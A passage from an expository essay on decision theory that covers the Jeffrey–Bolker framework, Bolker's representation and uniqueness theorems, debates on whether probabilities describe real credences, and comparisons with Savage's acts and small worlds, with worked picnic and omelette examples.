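A ≾ B exactly when ν(A)/P(A) ≤ ν(B)/P(B).

A signed measure is additive, as a probability is, but its values can be negative and need not add up to 1. The desirability V(A) is ν(A)/P(A). The mathematics first appeared in *Functions resembling quotients of measures* (Bolker, 1966), whose title refers to this kind of ratio. A year later, *A Simultaneous Axiomatization of Utility and Subjective Probability* (Bolker, 1967) presented the theorem as a foundation for Jeffrey's theory.

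It follows that ν(A) = P(A)·V(A), so ν is desirability discounted by probability. For the picnic, the three quantities are:

| Proposition | P | ν | V |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dry picnic | 0.3 | 3 | 10 |
| Wet picnic | 0.1 | −0.6 | −6 |
| Picnic | 0.4 | 2.4 | 6 |
| No picnic | 0.6 | −2.4 | −4 |
| Picnic or no picnic | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The probabilities of the dry and wet picnics add up to the probability of a picnic, and their values of ν add up to the value of ν for a picnic, but their desirabilities don't add up to the desirability of a picnic. Dividing the sum of the two values of ν by the sum of the two probabilities gives the desirability rule. More than one pair of P and ν usually fits the agent's preferences, but every such pair obeys the rule.

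In a later paper, *An Existence Theorem for The Logic of Decision*, Bolker explained what impartiality contributes. Suppose preferences satisfy averaging and some continuity conditions but not necessarily impartiality. Then there is still a function J(x, A) that increases with x and, for each x, is additive over incompatible propositions. The value of A is the number x at which J(x, A) = 0, and the agent prefers propositions with higher values. But without impartiality, A's weight in a disjunction can depend on the other propositions in it. For example, a parcel arriving on Monday might outweigh it arriving on Tuesday when the alternative is that it gets lost, but not when the alternative is that it arrives today, so we can't treat the weights as probabilities.

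Impartiality holds exactly when J can have the form x·P(A) − ν(A), which is zero when x = ν(A)/P(A). In notes for a talk, Bolker (1998) compared the axiom to the parallel postulate in geometry and called it a "thin disguise for fair coins and arbitrary gambles". This is a significant concession, because Jeffrey thought the main virtue of his theory was that it did not use gambles, and the theorem seems to need an axiom that partly replaces them.

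The theorem also assumes that the algebra is atomless, meaning that it has no most specific propositions. It therefore doesn't show that rational agents have no such propositions. The desirability rule doesn't need this assumption, so it applies even to the table, which contains only a few propositions.

The claim that Jeffrey's agent values only things she can think about faces a related problem. An infinite complete algebra contains uncountably many propositions, but a language with finitely long sentences can express only countably many. So nobody can entertain most of the propositions in Bolker's algebra, just as nobody can picture a complete world.

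*A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Theory* suggests an answer. Bolker's theorem needs only two structural assumptions that an agent could violate while still having probabilities and desirabilities: completeness and atomlessness. Both are plausible if they require only that the agent *could* extend her attitudes to a richer set of propositions, which seems to me the best way to understand the theorem. However, someone who believes in a utility function on worlds can similarly say that worlds are an idealized extension of what people actually think about.

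### Finite or countable additivity

A probability function is finitely additive if the probability of a disjunction of finitely many incompatible propositions is the sum of their probabilities. It is countably additive if this also holds for infinite sequences of incompatible propositions. Easwaran explains in *Why Countable Additivity* that everyone accepts finite additivity, but countable additivity is controversial.

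Accounts of Jeffrey's theory differ on whether it requires countable additivity or only finite additivity. Bradley's axioms require only finite additivity. Broome calls P and ν measures, which normally implies countable additivity, but he states the condition only for pairs of propositions. Joyce explicitly requires a countably additive probability.

Joyce's version is the right one for Bolker's theorem, because the axioms force countable additivity. To see why, suppose the father gives a probability of 50 per cent to his daughter visiting some day, but never more than 30 per cent to her visiting within n days, however large n is. Finite additivity allows this. Let Bₙ be the proposition that she visits, but not within n days. Its probability is always at least 20 per cent. No visit could make every Bₙ true, so their conjunction is the contradiction.

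Let A be the proposition that she never visits but writes every week, and suppose its desirability is 3. As n grows, "A or Bₙ" narrows to A in the limit, so by continuity the desirability of "A or Bₙ" must approach 3. But by assumption the father's probability for Bₙ never falls below 20 per cent, so this can happen only if the desirability of Bₙ also approaches 3. Let C be the proposition that she never visits and never writes, with a desirability of −5. The same argument with C in place of A shows that the desirability of Bₙ must approach −5. It can't approach both, so the probability of Bₙ must fall to zero after all. The probabilities of a first visit on each particular day therefore add up to 50 per cent, as countable additivity requires.

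The argument requires propositions ranked just above and just below A and C, which exist in Bolker's theory because desirabilities fill an interval. It also uses completeness and continuity, the two features that first suggested countable additivity. Completeness guarantees that the algebra contains "she visits some day", and continuity prevents probability from disappearing in the limit. Bolker's later account fits this conclusion, since he describes utility as the Radon–Nikodym derivative of ν with respect to P, a kind of density whose standard theory assumes countably additive measures.

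Countable additivity covers all disjunctions of incompatible propositions in the algebra, because any set of such propositions is countable. At most ten incompatible propositions can each have a probability of at least 1/10, at most a hundred can each have at least 1/100, and so on. Every proposition other than F has a positive probability, so it meets one of these thresholds.

The answer is different if the desirability rule is adopted without deriving it from preferences. A commenter on *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* proposed this, taking as axioms the usual laws of probability, the desirability rule and V(T) = 0. The rule applies to two propositions at a time, so it can't establish more than finite additivity, and the algebra need not contain infinite disjunctions. The Jeffrey–Bolker framework therefore has a weaker version that needs only the desirability rule and finitely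 additive probabilities, while Bolker's own theory is a stronger version with a complete, atomless algebra and countably additive probabilities.

### Constraints on values without worlds

An agent with a utility function on worlds also obeys the desirability rule, because averages of the utilities of worlds always satisfy it. The two views differ on why the rule holds.

Suppose a woman values a dry picnic at 10, but at 4 with wasps and 12 without. On the reductive view, the utilities of worlds, together with her probabilities, determine which of these numbers is wrong. In Jeffrey's theory, there need not be a fact about which one is wrong. She has to change something, but no proposition has a value that the others must fit, so the theory allows any change that makes her attitudes coherent.

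Broome points out that an atomless algebra contains nothing that could serve as an outcome. Even the value of Savage's refreshing swim depends on how likely the swimmer thinks cramp is, and how bad cramp would be depends on how likely she thinks drowning is. Every desirability therefore depends on both what the agent believes and what she wants. If the woman learns that there are more wasps than usual this year, the value of a dry picnic falls on either view. On the reductive view, however, the utilities of the worlds stay the same, while in Bolker's algebra no proposition has a value independent of probability.

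Broome considers this a strong objection to treating anything as an outcome, but not a conclusive one, because complete possible worlds might have values that don't depend on anyone's beliefs. He describes propositions as sets of possible worlds, which is compatible with an atomless algebra as long as no set in the algebra contains just one world. Jeffrey's theory therefore allows for complete worlds but doesn't require them, because an agent never has to assign a value to one.

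## Whether the numbers describe a state of mind

Bolker's theorem supplies a probability P and a desirability V for any agent whose preferences satisfy his axioms. He also stated a uniqueness theorem, which implies that a whole family of such pairs usually represents the same preferences. Her preferences alone therefore usually don't determine which pair, if any, measures how confident she is and how much she wants things to be true.

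### One ranking, many probabilities

If P and V represent an agent's preferences, every other pair that represents them has the form

P′(A) = P(A)·(c·V(A) + d)

V′(A) = (a·V(A) + b) / (c·V(A) + d)

where a, b, c and d are real numbers that meet three conditions:

- ad − bc > 0, which keeps the ranking the right way up.
- c·V(A) + d > 0 for every A except F, which keeps the probabilities positive.
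- c·V(T) + d = 1, which gives the tautology a probability of 1.

If c is 0, then d is 1, the probabilities stay the same, and only the unit and zero point of V can change. Any other value of c changes the probabilities too.

Suppose that exactly one of A and B is true, that each has a probability of 1/2, and that V(A) = 1 and V(B) = −1. With a = d = 1, b = 0 and c = 1/2, the new probabilities are 1/2 · 3/2 = 3/4 for A and 1/2 · 1/2 = 1/4 for B, and the new desirabilities are 2/3 and −2. The agent still prefers A to B, and the tautology still has a desirability of 0, because 3/4 · 2/3 + 1/4 · (−2) = 0. But she thinks A and B equally likely on the first description, whereas on the second she thinks A three times as likely as B and minds B much more than she welcomes A.

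To see why this works in general, recall that ν(A) = P(A)·V(A), and that ν and P both add up over incompatible propositions. P′ is c·ν + d·P, and P′·V′ is a·ν + b·P, so these add up as well, and the new pair obeys the desirability rule. The ranking is the same because

V′(B) − V′(A) = (ad − bc)·(V(B) − V(A)) / [(c·V(A) + d)·(c·V(B) + d)],

and everything on the right except V(B) − V(A) is positive.

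The change can be large. For the woman who gave a picnic a probability of 40 per cent, keeping a, b and d as before and setting c = 0.1 gives:

| Proposition | P | V | P′ | V′ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dry picnic | 0.3 | 10 | 0.6 | 5 |
| Wet picnic | 0.1 | −6 | 0.04 | −15 |
| Picnic | 0.4 | 6 | 0.64 | 3.75 |
| No picnic | 0.6 | −4 | 0.36 | −6.67 |

We therefore can't tell from her ranking of these propositions whether she thinks a picnic is more likely than not. We can give the picnic any probability between 16 and 80 per cent by choosing c between −1/10 and 1/6.

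Some probabilities are the same in every representation. If V(T) = 0, then d = 1, so any proposition with a desirability of 0 keeps its probability. For example, the probability of "heads" stays the same if she doesn't care how the coin lands. If two propositions are equally desirable, the ratio of their probabilities also stays the same.

The freedom also shrinks as desirabilities become more extreme. When the woman remembered the wasps, a dry picnic without them had a desirability of 13. With that proposition included, c must be above −1/13, and the lowest possible probability for the picnic rises from 16 to about 22 per cent.

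If desirabilities have neither an upper nor a lower limit, c must be 0, so there is only one probability function. Suppose that a pointer stopping in the first fraction t of a dial has a desirability of 2/√t, for t up to one half, and that its stopping in the last fraction t has a desirability of −2/√t. If c were 0.1, the last hundredth of the dial, with a desirability of −20, would get a probability of 0.01 · (1 − 2) = −0.01. A smaller positive c would give a negative probability to a smaller part of the dial, and a negative c would do the same at the other end.

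### Propositions as arrows

Vladimir Nesov gave the first version of a geometrical picture that makes this easier to see. In 2009 he pointed out that if we rescale utilities so that they are positive and average 1, then probability times utility is itself a probability measure. The expected utility of a proposition is then the ratio of this second measure to the original probability. In the example of A and B, adding 2 to the desirabilities and halving the results gives 3/2 and 1/2, so the second measure is 3/4 for A and 1/4 for B, the same as P′.

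Scott Garrabrant represented this with arrows, in a picture Demski later wrote up. Each proposition is an arrow from the origin, with P as its horizontal coordinate and ν, or P·V, as its vertical one. When A and B are incompatible, placing their arrows end to end gives the arrow for "A or B". The slope of an arrow is the proposition's desirability, so the agent prefers whichever proposition's arrow points further anticlockwise.

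The order of the arrows doesn't depend on where we drew the axes, and it stays the same if we rotate or stretch the whole picture without reflecting it. To read off probabilities, we need a line through the origin with all the arrows on one side. The probability of a proposition is the distance of its arrowhead from this line, scaled so that the tautology gets 1. Usually several lines meet this condition, and each gives different probabilities. But if desirabilities are unbounded in both directions, some arrows point almost straight up and others almost straight down, so only the vertical axis has all the arrows on one side.

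Demski gives an example with two paths. In one possible world, the left path leads to a golden city, worth 1, and the right path to bandits, worth −1. In the other world, the left path leads to a swamp, worth −0.5, and the right path to a pleasant village, worth 0.5. The agent thinks the two worlds are equally likely and has no idea which path she will take, so each of the four combinations of world and path has a probability of 1/4. The desirability of going left is therefore 0.25, and that of going right is −0.25.

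After the picture is rotated by 30 degrees, going left is still better, at 0.97 against 0.29 for going right. But the probability that the golden city exists is now about 25 per cent if she goes left and about 69 per cent if she goes right. On this description, she treats her choice of path as evidence about where the paths lead.

A commenter couldn't see how her choice could be correlated with a hidden fact like this. Demski agreed that the correlation was peculiar but said it follows from the axioms. He takes the picture to suggest that probability and utility are meaningless in isolation, and that a probability may be better understood as how much an agent cares about what happens in a given world.

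Another, more sceptical commenter asked why we should call the denominator probability at all if we start with only preferences and write them as a ratio. Samet and Schmeidler (2019) say that Bolker's axioms guarantee such a ratio of two measures, in a model without consequences. We need a further reason to identify one of these measures with the agent's beliefs.

### Realism and constructivism

Philosophers disagree about whether the numbers describe anything in the agent's mind. Elliott (2026) distinguishes two views in *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory*. Constructivists hold that preferences are fundamental and that probabilities summarize patterns in them. Realists hold that probabilities measure degrees of confidence, or "credences", which exist in the agent's mind and help to cause her preferences.

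Formalists and realists have a parallel dispute about utility. In *Must rational intentions maximize utility?*, Wedgwood explains that formalists think the only psychological facts are about how the agent ranks things, and that a utility function redescribes this ranking. Realists think the strength of a preference is a further fact about the agent, and that the ranking is only evidence of it.

Wedgwood points out that formalists and realists differ over structural assumptions such as completeness, which an agent could violate while still maximizing expected utility. For a formalist, having a utility function is the same thing as satisfying the axioms, so someone with no preferences about most of the propositions in an infinite algebra doesn't have one. A realist can say that she does, although this doesn't follow from the theorem.

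Realists can't justify the axioms just by defining preference as a higher expectation of something. Wedgwood considers defining "preferring" A to B as expecting more money from A. Such preferences are automatically transitive, but they have little to do with rational choice, because nobody who acted on them would pay more for insurance than its expected payout. Utility would also be redundant, since expected money would already measure the preferences.

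The picnic is a hard case for constructivists. If only the woman's preferences among propositions determine how confident she is, and her desirabilities are bounded, there may be no fact about whether she is more confident of a picnic than of heads. It seems odd that this should depend on whether her hopes and fears have a limit. For a realist, one further fact about her confidence can remove the ambiguity. Suppose she is exactly as confident of a wet picnic as she is that a fair ten-sided die, whose outcome doesn't matter to her, will show a seven. The probability of a seven is 0.1 in every representation, so the probability of a wet picnic must also be 0.1. That forces c to be 0, which fixes all her other probabilities.

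A constructivist could answer that her confidence shows in which of the two she would rather bet on. This is Savage's method, but it requires preferences about bets, which Jeffrey wanted to do without.

### Zynda's rival representations

Even Savage's method leaves the numbers open to question. He proved that only one probability function fits the agent's preferences if she maximizes expected utility. In 2000 the philosopher Lyle Zynda pointed out that other functions fit equally well if she maximizes something else. For example, each probability p can be replaced with 9p + 1, as long as 1 is subtracted from each new number before it is used to weight a utility. Every option then gets nine times its old expected utility, so the ranking is the same. But the new numbers aren't probabilities, because they run from 1 to 10 and the numbers for a proposition and its negation add up to 11.

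Elliott adds several more rivals. For the cook who is 90 per cent sure that the sixth egg is good, they could look like this:

| Belief numbers | Egg good | Egg rotten | What else has to change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Probability p | 0.9 | 0.1 | Nothing |
| 10p | 9 | 1 | Nothing |
| 9p + 1 (Zynda) | 9.1 | 1.9 | Subtract 1 before weighting |
| 10 to the power p | 7.94 | 1.26 | Use utilities as exponents and multiply the results |
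| p squared | 0.81 | 0.01 | Add an attitude to risk that takes the square root |
| Even odds | 0.5 | 0.5 | Multiply utilities by 1.8 if the egg is good and by 0.2 if it is rotten |

The cook prefers the saucer to the bowl in every row. In the last row, for example, the saucer gets 0.5 · 1.8 · 0.95 + 0.5 · 0.2 · 0.75 = 0.93 and the bowl gets 0.5 · 1.8 · 1 = 0.9, as before.

A constructivist takes the six rows to be ways of writing down the same preferences, but a realist has to say which of them describe the same state of mind. The strictest answer, which Elliott calls numerical realism, is that at most one set of numbers can be correct. He sees it in Alan Hájek's reply to Zynda. Hájek said that the view that rational credences obey the probability axioms is about probability functions, and 9p + 1 isn't one. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* points out that this answers Zynda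 only if a credence has a single correct numerical representation. But a credence is a state of mind, not a function, and different numbers may represent it correctly, just as the same length can be measured in metres or inches.

Scalar realists accept changes of unit, so they treat p and 10p as equivalent, but they reject other transformations. Elliott thinks this is still too strict. Suppose we write a length of m metres as 10 to the power m. Sticks of 2 and 3 metres become 100 and 1,000, and we find their combined length by multiplying instead of adding: 100 · 1,000 = 100,000, which stands for 5 metres. The scale is inconvenient but loses no information. We have to rewrite any law that involves length, though. Under Hooke's law, the force a spring exerts is proportional to how far it is stretched. If we put the new numbers into the old formula, an unstretched spring would exert a force,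 because 0 metres becomes 1.

On Elliott's own view, structural realism, the first four rows of the table express one psychological structure in different formats, each with its own version of the expected utility formula. Roughly, two decision theories have the same structure if we can translate one into the other by converting belief numbers and utilities separately, each by a fixed rule, without changing the resulting preferences. Converting them separately matters because expected utility theory allows any combination of beliefs and utilities.

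The last row fails this test. The same omelette needs one utility if the egg is good and another if it is rotten, so no rule can convert the old utilities one by one. This cook thinks the two cases equally likely and cares nine times as much about what happens in one of them. A commenter on Demski's post mentioned a well-known counterpart in finance. The prices that cautious investors will pay also fit investors who are neutral about risk but overestimate the chance of losses. On Elliott's view, these are different states of mind with the same behaviour.

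The fifth row is less clear-cut, because the squared number and the attitude to risk might together make up what we ordinarily call a credence of 0.9. In that case, the squared number alone is only part of the credence.

Bolker's transformation also fails the test. A and B both started with a probability of 1/2, but one ended with 3/4 and the other with 1/4, so a proposition's probability under P doesn't determine its probability under P′. We also need to know how desirable the proposition is. A structural realist therefore has good reason to think the two descriptions of the picnic describe different people, even though their preferences among propositions wouldn't distinguish them.

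Zynda drew a weaker conclusion from his example. He suggested that a credence's only real features are those that all the rival representations share. He thought this left only the order, meaning which things the agent is more confident of than others. Elliott objects that the metre scale and the exponential scale don't share addition, yet addition in metres represents something real. *Qualitative Grounds of Quantitative Probability* also goes beyond the order and looks for a theorem that makes ratios of confidence meaningful where comparisons of confidence can't explain them. In the Jeffrey–Bolker framework, Zynda's principle would leave even less than he supposed, because the rival representations disagree about whether "picnic" or "no picnic" is more probable.

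### Starting from probability and utility

If credences and desires are real and come before preferences, perhaps decision theory should start with them, as Easwaran (2014) argues in *Decision Theory without Representation Theorems*. He says "maximize expected utility" can't be advice on the orthodox view, because having certain probabilities and utilities just is having preferences that fit them, so if someone's preferences don't fit the numbers, the numbers aren't hers. It might be advice if her more orderly preferences determined the numbers, and the numbers were then used to correct her other preferences. That would require her preferences to divide up in this way, and a reason to correct the second group by the first, and it isn't obvious that either exists.

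Easwaran also doubts that the rules for belief come from belief's role in action. Many philosophers think they come from the aim of believing what is true, and Joyce has argued from that aim, without mentioning preferences, that degrees of belief should be probabilities. But a representation theorem doesn't guarantee that the probabilities constructed from someone's preferences are her degrees of belief. Easwaran would rather start with her degrees of belief and use them to explain why her preferences should satisfy the axioms.

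His own theory builds a ranking in stages. It starts with cases where one act is clearly better, then adds cases where the agent ought to be indifferent. If she ought to prefer A to B and be indifferent between B and C, she ought to prefer A to C.

Suppose a fair coin is tossed. Act A gives a utility of 3 on heads and 1 on tails, while act B gives 0 on heads and 2 on tails. Neither act is better on both heads and tails. But it shouldn't matter which side of a fair coin gives which prize, so B is as good as an act with its prizes swapped, which gives 2 on heads and 0 on tails. A is better than the swapped act on both sides, so an agent should prefer A to B. This argument uses the coin's probabilities to justify treating B and the swapped act as equally good, without averaging utilities.

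Later stages never reverse the comparisons made in earlier ones, and some options can remain unranked. Easwaran allows, for example, that a life in the army and a life in the priesthood might be too different to compare. Someone who rejects part of expected utility theory can replace one stage without starting again.

Easwaran's approach also allows games with infinite expected utility. In the St. Petersburg game, someone tosses a coin until it lands heads and wins 2 units of utility if that happens on the first toss, 4 on the second, 8 on the third, and so on. Each possible ending contributes 1 to the expected utility, so the total is infinite. Easwaran complains that the usual axioms exclude such games instead of providing guidance about them, and he cites Vann McGee's argument that axioms of this kind require utility to be bounded.

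In Bolker's theory, desirabilities can be unbounded, as on the dial, but only if extremely good or bad news is improbable enough for ν to stay finite. The St. Petersburg game violates this condition because every possible ending adds the same amount to ν. So an agent can have desirabilities that are unbounded above and below, and therefore a unique probability function, without being able to value every gamble that could be constructed from them.

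Easwaran doesn't claim to have refuted the orthodox view. If we start from credences and utilities, we can no longer define them through preferences, so we need another account of what they are. But anyone who thinks that people act partly because of what they believe needs such an account anyway.

### What people seem to do when they decide

Demski prefers the Jeffrey–Bolker framework partly because of how he thinks human minds work. He finds it hard to believe that humans have a utility function, even approximately, and much easier to believe that they "have expectations on propositions". He suggests that something like this might even be true at the level of neurons, although the expectations wouldn't obey the axioms exactly. People can compare two events fairly easily, but comparing two descriptions of the entire world is almost impossible.

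One commenter reports the opposite experience. He judges how good an action would be by considering what would happen if he took it, how likely the outcome is to have the features he cares about, and how good those features are. The process is rough and often doesn't involve numbers, but it looks to him like a limited version of weighing utilities by probabilities. Using the Jeffrey–Bolker framework seems to him to require pretending that none of this happens.

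Another reader found no such division in his own thinking. He was choosing between a video game with a friend, some work with a colleague, and playing the piano. Each option could come to seem better or worse; for example, the game might turn out to involve solving problems together, or his friend might be bored. When he imagined such changes, his picture of what he would be doing changed, and he noticed no second step in which he applied a utility function to it. The first commenter agreed that these weren't changes in values, but he would describe them as changes in how likely the various outcomes are.

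In reply to the first commenter, Demski pointed out that Jeffrey's agent can also think about consequences. She can value "I play the piano" by splitting it into good and bad evenings and weighing each by its likelihood. The commenter's description of his own thinking fits the framework quite well, because he also weighs outcomes by their likelihood and the outcomes he imagines leave out nearly everything about the world.

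Demski also sees it as an advantage that the framework doesn't completely separate probability from desirability, since experience suggests some "wiggle room" between the two. This is true of some decisions, as when a man who won't ride a motorcycle doesn't know whether he thinks a crash is likely or just finds the thought of one unbearable. But people can often tell the difference. The woman planning the picnic could compare her confidence in it with her confidence in a coin toss without asking how much she wants a picnic.

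The framework is an unrealistic description of anyone's mind in other ways too. It requires a preference between any two events, however unrelated, which Demski admits "might be a little absurd". And we can't tell by introspection whether a person's valuations depend on the values of complete outcomes, because people stop adding detail long before they reach a complete outcome.

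## Savage's acts against Jeffrey's propositions

An agent's preferences determine a single probability function in Savage's theory, but usually a range of them in Bolker's. Savage gets the extra precision by requiring many more preferences. His agent must rank every function from states to consequences, most of which don't correspond to anything she could do.

The omelette example shows how quickly Savage's acts multiply. The cook's three acts lead to six different consequences, and the egg is either good or rotten, so there are 6 · 6 = 36 ways to assign a consequence to each state. Savage's theory requires her to have preferences among all 36. One of them gives her a six-egg omelette if the egg is good and a five-egg omelette with no saucer to wash if it is rotten. She would like to perform this act, but she could do so only if she knew whether the egg was good before breaking it. Another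 has her lose one good egg if the sixth egg is rotten, which is a contradiction, since the other five are in the omelette.

*Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* (Daniel Herrmann, Aydin Mohseni and Ben Levinstein, February 2025) gives a more dramatic example of an act that leads to nuclear war if it rains and to an alien attack if it doesn't. An agent may be certain that nothing she does could make the weather determine which of these catastrophes happens. Savage's axioms still require her to compare this act with one that swaps the two catastrophes. Bolker thought it unreasonable to ask people for preferences about things they feel can't occur.

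A defender of Savage can answer that decision theory deals in hypothetical preferences anyway. Samet and Schmeidler (2022), in *Desirability relations in Savage’s model of decision making*, point out that we can't arrange for someone to choose between only two acts for every pair of acts. Jeffrey's theory also relies on hypothetical preferences, since his agent usually can't control which propositions are true. But Savage's proof requires us to imagine some choices that make no sense, which is different from imagining unusual ones.

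### Constant acts

A constant act produces the same consequence in every state. Savage uses such acts to rank consequences. To find out whether the cook prefers a six-egg omelette to a five-egg one, he asks which she would choose if she were sure to get it whether or not the sixth egg is good. Her real acts have different consequences depending on the egg, so her preference for one act over another doesn't tell us how she ranks the individual consequences. Constant acts also serve as the guaranteed prizes that Savage compares with gambles to measure utility, as Bangkok did for the traveller.

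Gaifman and Liu (2017), in *A simpler and more realistic subjective decision theory*, note that Savage never states the assumption that every consequence has a constant act, although his proof depends on it. They describe a traveller who chooses to fly to a nearby city instead of taking the train. If the flight leaves, the consequence is something like arriving by plane at a certain time. If the airline cancels the flight, that consequence is impossible, yet the assumption requires an act that still delivers it or something of exactly equal utility.

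Gaifman and Liu prove that two constant acts are enough, as long as the agent isn't indifferent between them. Savage's other postulates then assign a utility to every consequence that some available act could produce with positive probability. The result covers acts with finitely many possible consequences, which they consider sufficient for real decisions.

This only partly solves the problem, because they keep Savage's assumption that an agent can splice acts together, following one if an event occurs and another if it doesn't. Suppose the cook's two constant acts produce a six-egg omelette and a ruined one. Splicing these with her three real acts gives 16 functions instead of 36. This eliminates the contradictory loss of a good egg, but keeps the act that requires her to know in advance whether the egg is good.

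Other theories have replaced constant acts with equally strange requirements. Brad Armendt built a causal decision theory on an earlier theory of Fishburn's, which requires that for any two events E and F, there is an act that the agent prefers given E to the same act given F. Suppose E is an asteroid destroying all life in five minutes and F is a thousand years of peace and happiness. *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Theory* concludes that there is no act the agent would prefer given E to the same act given F.

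Its objection is that these theories require a person to have preferences about acts she regards as impossible, and she couldn't reasonably extend her preferences that far. Bolker's theory also idealizes, but a reasonable person could extend her preferences to meet its requirements.

### Richness and austerity

Herrmann and his co-authors turn these complaints into a general test. An agent is part of the physical world, they argue, and a theory should describe her world as she sees it, herself included. They propose two conditions:

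- Richness: the model includes every proposition the agent can meaningfully consider, such as "I will pick up the pen" or "tomorrow I will be fairly sure of rain".
- Austerity: the model includes only events that she considers genuinely possible.

They argue that Savage's framework fails both. The cook can't assign a probability to breaking the egg into the bowl, because that is an act and only sets of states have probabilities. The 36 functions also include some she knows are impossible.

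We can make Savage's framework richer by letting states include facts about the agent, but only by adding more impossible cases. We can add "the cook is cautious by nature" to the description of a state. But if we add "the cook throws the egg away", then breaking the egg into the bowl needs a consequence in a state where she throws it away, because every act must have a consequence in every state.

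Jeffrey's framework does better on richness, because "I throw the egg away" is a proposition like any other. It also avoids the act that ties catastrophes to the weather. If an agent gives a small chance to "it rains and there is a nuclear war" and to "it doesn't rain and aliens attack", she must also have an attitude to "one of these two things happens". But that is terrible news with a tiny probability, and she doesn't have to imagine an act that guarantees it. If she thinks an alien attack is impossible, the disjunction reduces to rain with a nuclear war.

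But Jeffrey's framework isn't austere in every respect, because Bolker's complete algebra contains uncountably many propositions, most of which nobody could ever entertain. Savage's proof also assumed an algebra with infinite disjunctions, which he found odd because he didn't want to require countable additivity. Gaifman and Liu prove that his theory can do without them. Bolker's theorem can't, so in this respect Savage's framework stays closer to what an agent can think about.

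### Events of probability zero

Formally, austerity means leaving out every event with probability zero. One reader of the essay objected that such events can happen. A physical constant, for example, might have any of infinitely many values, each with probability zero, yet it has one of them.

The pointer on the dial raises the same problem, because Bolker's algebra equates the proposition that the pointer stops at exactly 0.3 with the contradiction. Suppose a woman will win a house if the pointer stops there. She understands the proposition, doesn't think it impossible and would be delighted if it were true, so richness requires the model to include it.

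The best reply is that the agent could never learn from a measurement that the pointer had stopped at exactly 0.3, only that it was in some interval, perhaps a very narrow one, and the algebra contains all the intervals. This is a good answer if desirability applies only to news she could receive. But richness was supposed to cover whatever she can consider, and people consider exact values. The two conditions fit together only for an agent who gives a positive probability to everything she thinks possible.

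Austerity also explains why an agent who is certain she will stay home can't compare going to the lake with going to the cinema. *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Theory* proposes solving this with Rényi–Popper measures, which treat conditional probabilities as basic instead of defining them as ratios. The probability that she swims, given that she goes to the lake, can then be 0.7 even though she is sure she won't go. This lets her compare the two outings again, but only because the model now includes things she has ruled out.

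A defender of austerity could say that the agent doesn't need this comparison. "I should have gone to the lake" may just mean that she should go next weekend, which is still possible. That seems right for weekend outings, but it is less convincing when someone looks back on a decision she will never face again.

### Small worlds

Savage limited what an agent must think about by confining his theory to small worlds. Binmore (2017), in *On the Foundations of Decision Theory*, recalls that Savage called it "preposterous" and "utterly ridiculous" to apply the theory outside a small world. According to *Making decisions in large worlds*, Savage explained the idea with two proverbs. You can always look before you leap in a small world, but a large world has some bridges you can't cross until you come to them.

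The omelette example uses a small world with two states. It leaves out who is coming to dinner, what else there is to eat and whether the shop that sold the egg is reliable. This is harmless only if considering these things would not change the cook's preferences about the omelette.

They can fail to agree even when she obeys every postulate. Suppose she is 90 per cent sure that the sixth egg is good. If it is rotten, the rest of her shopping has probably gone off too, so the omelette will be the whole dinner and any difference between omelettes matters twice as much. Let g be an act's small-world utility if the egg is good, and r its utility if the egg is rotten. She then ranks acts by

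0.9 · g + 0.1 · 2 · r = 0.9 · g + 0.2 · r.

Savage's postulates allow this, because she still ranks the consequences in the same order in both states. But his theorem requires weights that add up to one, so we divide the weights by 1.1. This gives a probability of about 18 per cent that the egg is rotten, although she thinks it is 10 per cent. Savage knew that a small world could mislead in this way. He thought it unlikely, but had no practical test for it.

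Jeffrey's framework handles the case more easily because "a six-egg omelette and a rotten sixth egg" and "a six-egg omelette and a good sixth egg" are different propositions, which can have different desirabilities. When the cook starts to think about the rest of the dinner, the desirability rule connects the values of the new, more detailed propositions with those of the old ones. Her preferences may still not reveal that she thinks the chance of a rotten egg is 10 per cent, because Bolker's theorem usually leaves a range of probabilities, but the theory won't single out the wrong one.

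Shafer (1986), in *Savage Revisited*, instead regards small worlds as frameworks that people construct to make judgements. An expected utility analysis is then an argument by analogy, which compares a real decision with that of a gambler in a game of pure chance. The analogy is sometimes convincing, but in other cases a different argument is better. On this view, people may have no preferences about a larger world for the small world to match. But accepting this view means giving up the claim that Savage's postulates show what rationality requires in every decision.

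### Probabilities for one's own acts

The philosophers Isaac Levi and Wolfgang Spohn thought Savage was right to separate acts from events. They argued that an agent should not assign probabilities to the options she is choosing between.

One reason against assigning probabilities to acts an agent is still deciding on is that bets can't measure them. Suppose a woman is deciding whether to go to the lake, and we offer her a hundred dollars if she goes. Her answer doesn't show how likely she thought she was to go, because the offer has given her a reason to go. Another reason is that while she is still deciding, she should regard what she does as up to her. Her opinion about what she will do should depend on her decision, so she can't base the decision on that opinion.

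The point about betting is mostly a problem for people who define probabilities by bets, which Jeffrey didn't. As for the second, her prediction does no work in his ranking of acts. The desirability of an act A is

V(A) = Σ P(S given A) · V(A and S),

where the sum runs over the relevant states S. The probability of A itself doesn't appear. It affects only where the zero point of the scale lies, which makes no difference to the ranking. Jeffrey's agent must give every option some positive probability, but whether it is 1 per cent or 99 per cent doesn't matter to her choice.

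Samet and Schmeidler give a reason to include the probability even if it is idle, using a sequel to the omelette example. The shopkeeper who sold the cook the sixth egg can tell good eggs from rotten ones. He wants her to come back, and she will never find out that the egg was rotten if she throws it away. What he sells her therefore depends on what he expects her to do. To reason about his expectations, the cook needs to represent her own act as something he has beliefs about.

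The economist Robert Aumann's 1987 model of games meets this need by including every player's decision in the description of each state. It also gives each player a probability distribution over these states, and so over her own decisions. Levi and Spohn could accept including decisions in states but reject giving players probabilities for their own decisions, since the cook can think about the shopkeeper's probability for her act without having one herself. Their view then still seems tenable as a view about deliberation, but including decisions in states means that Savage's separation of acts from events is too strict for games.

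### Evidential and causal versions

Another objection is that Jeffrey's framework has evidential decision theory built in. An act's desirability depends on what the act is evidence for, so the framework favours acting nicely in the case of the two similar twins, even though neither twin can influence the other.

*Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* replies that the framework describes an agent's beliefs and values, and that "choose the act with the highest desirability" is only one decision rule she could follow. This reply would be weak if no other rule had an equally good foundation. Bolker's theorem supports the evidential rule, and for a long time causal decision theorists had nothing comparable.

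Joyce supplied it in *A Representation Theorem for Causal Decision Theory*. His theorem starts with two kinds of comparison that an agent makes under suppositions, one of likelihood and one of preference. She might think rain is more likely supposing she stays at home than snow is supposing she goes out, and she might also prefer one to the other. If these comparisons satisfy his axioms, each supposition C has a probability function P( · ‖ C), which describes what she believes when she supposes C, and a desirability function calculated from it.

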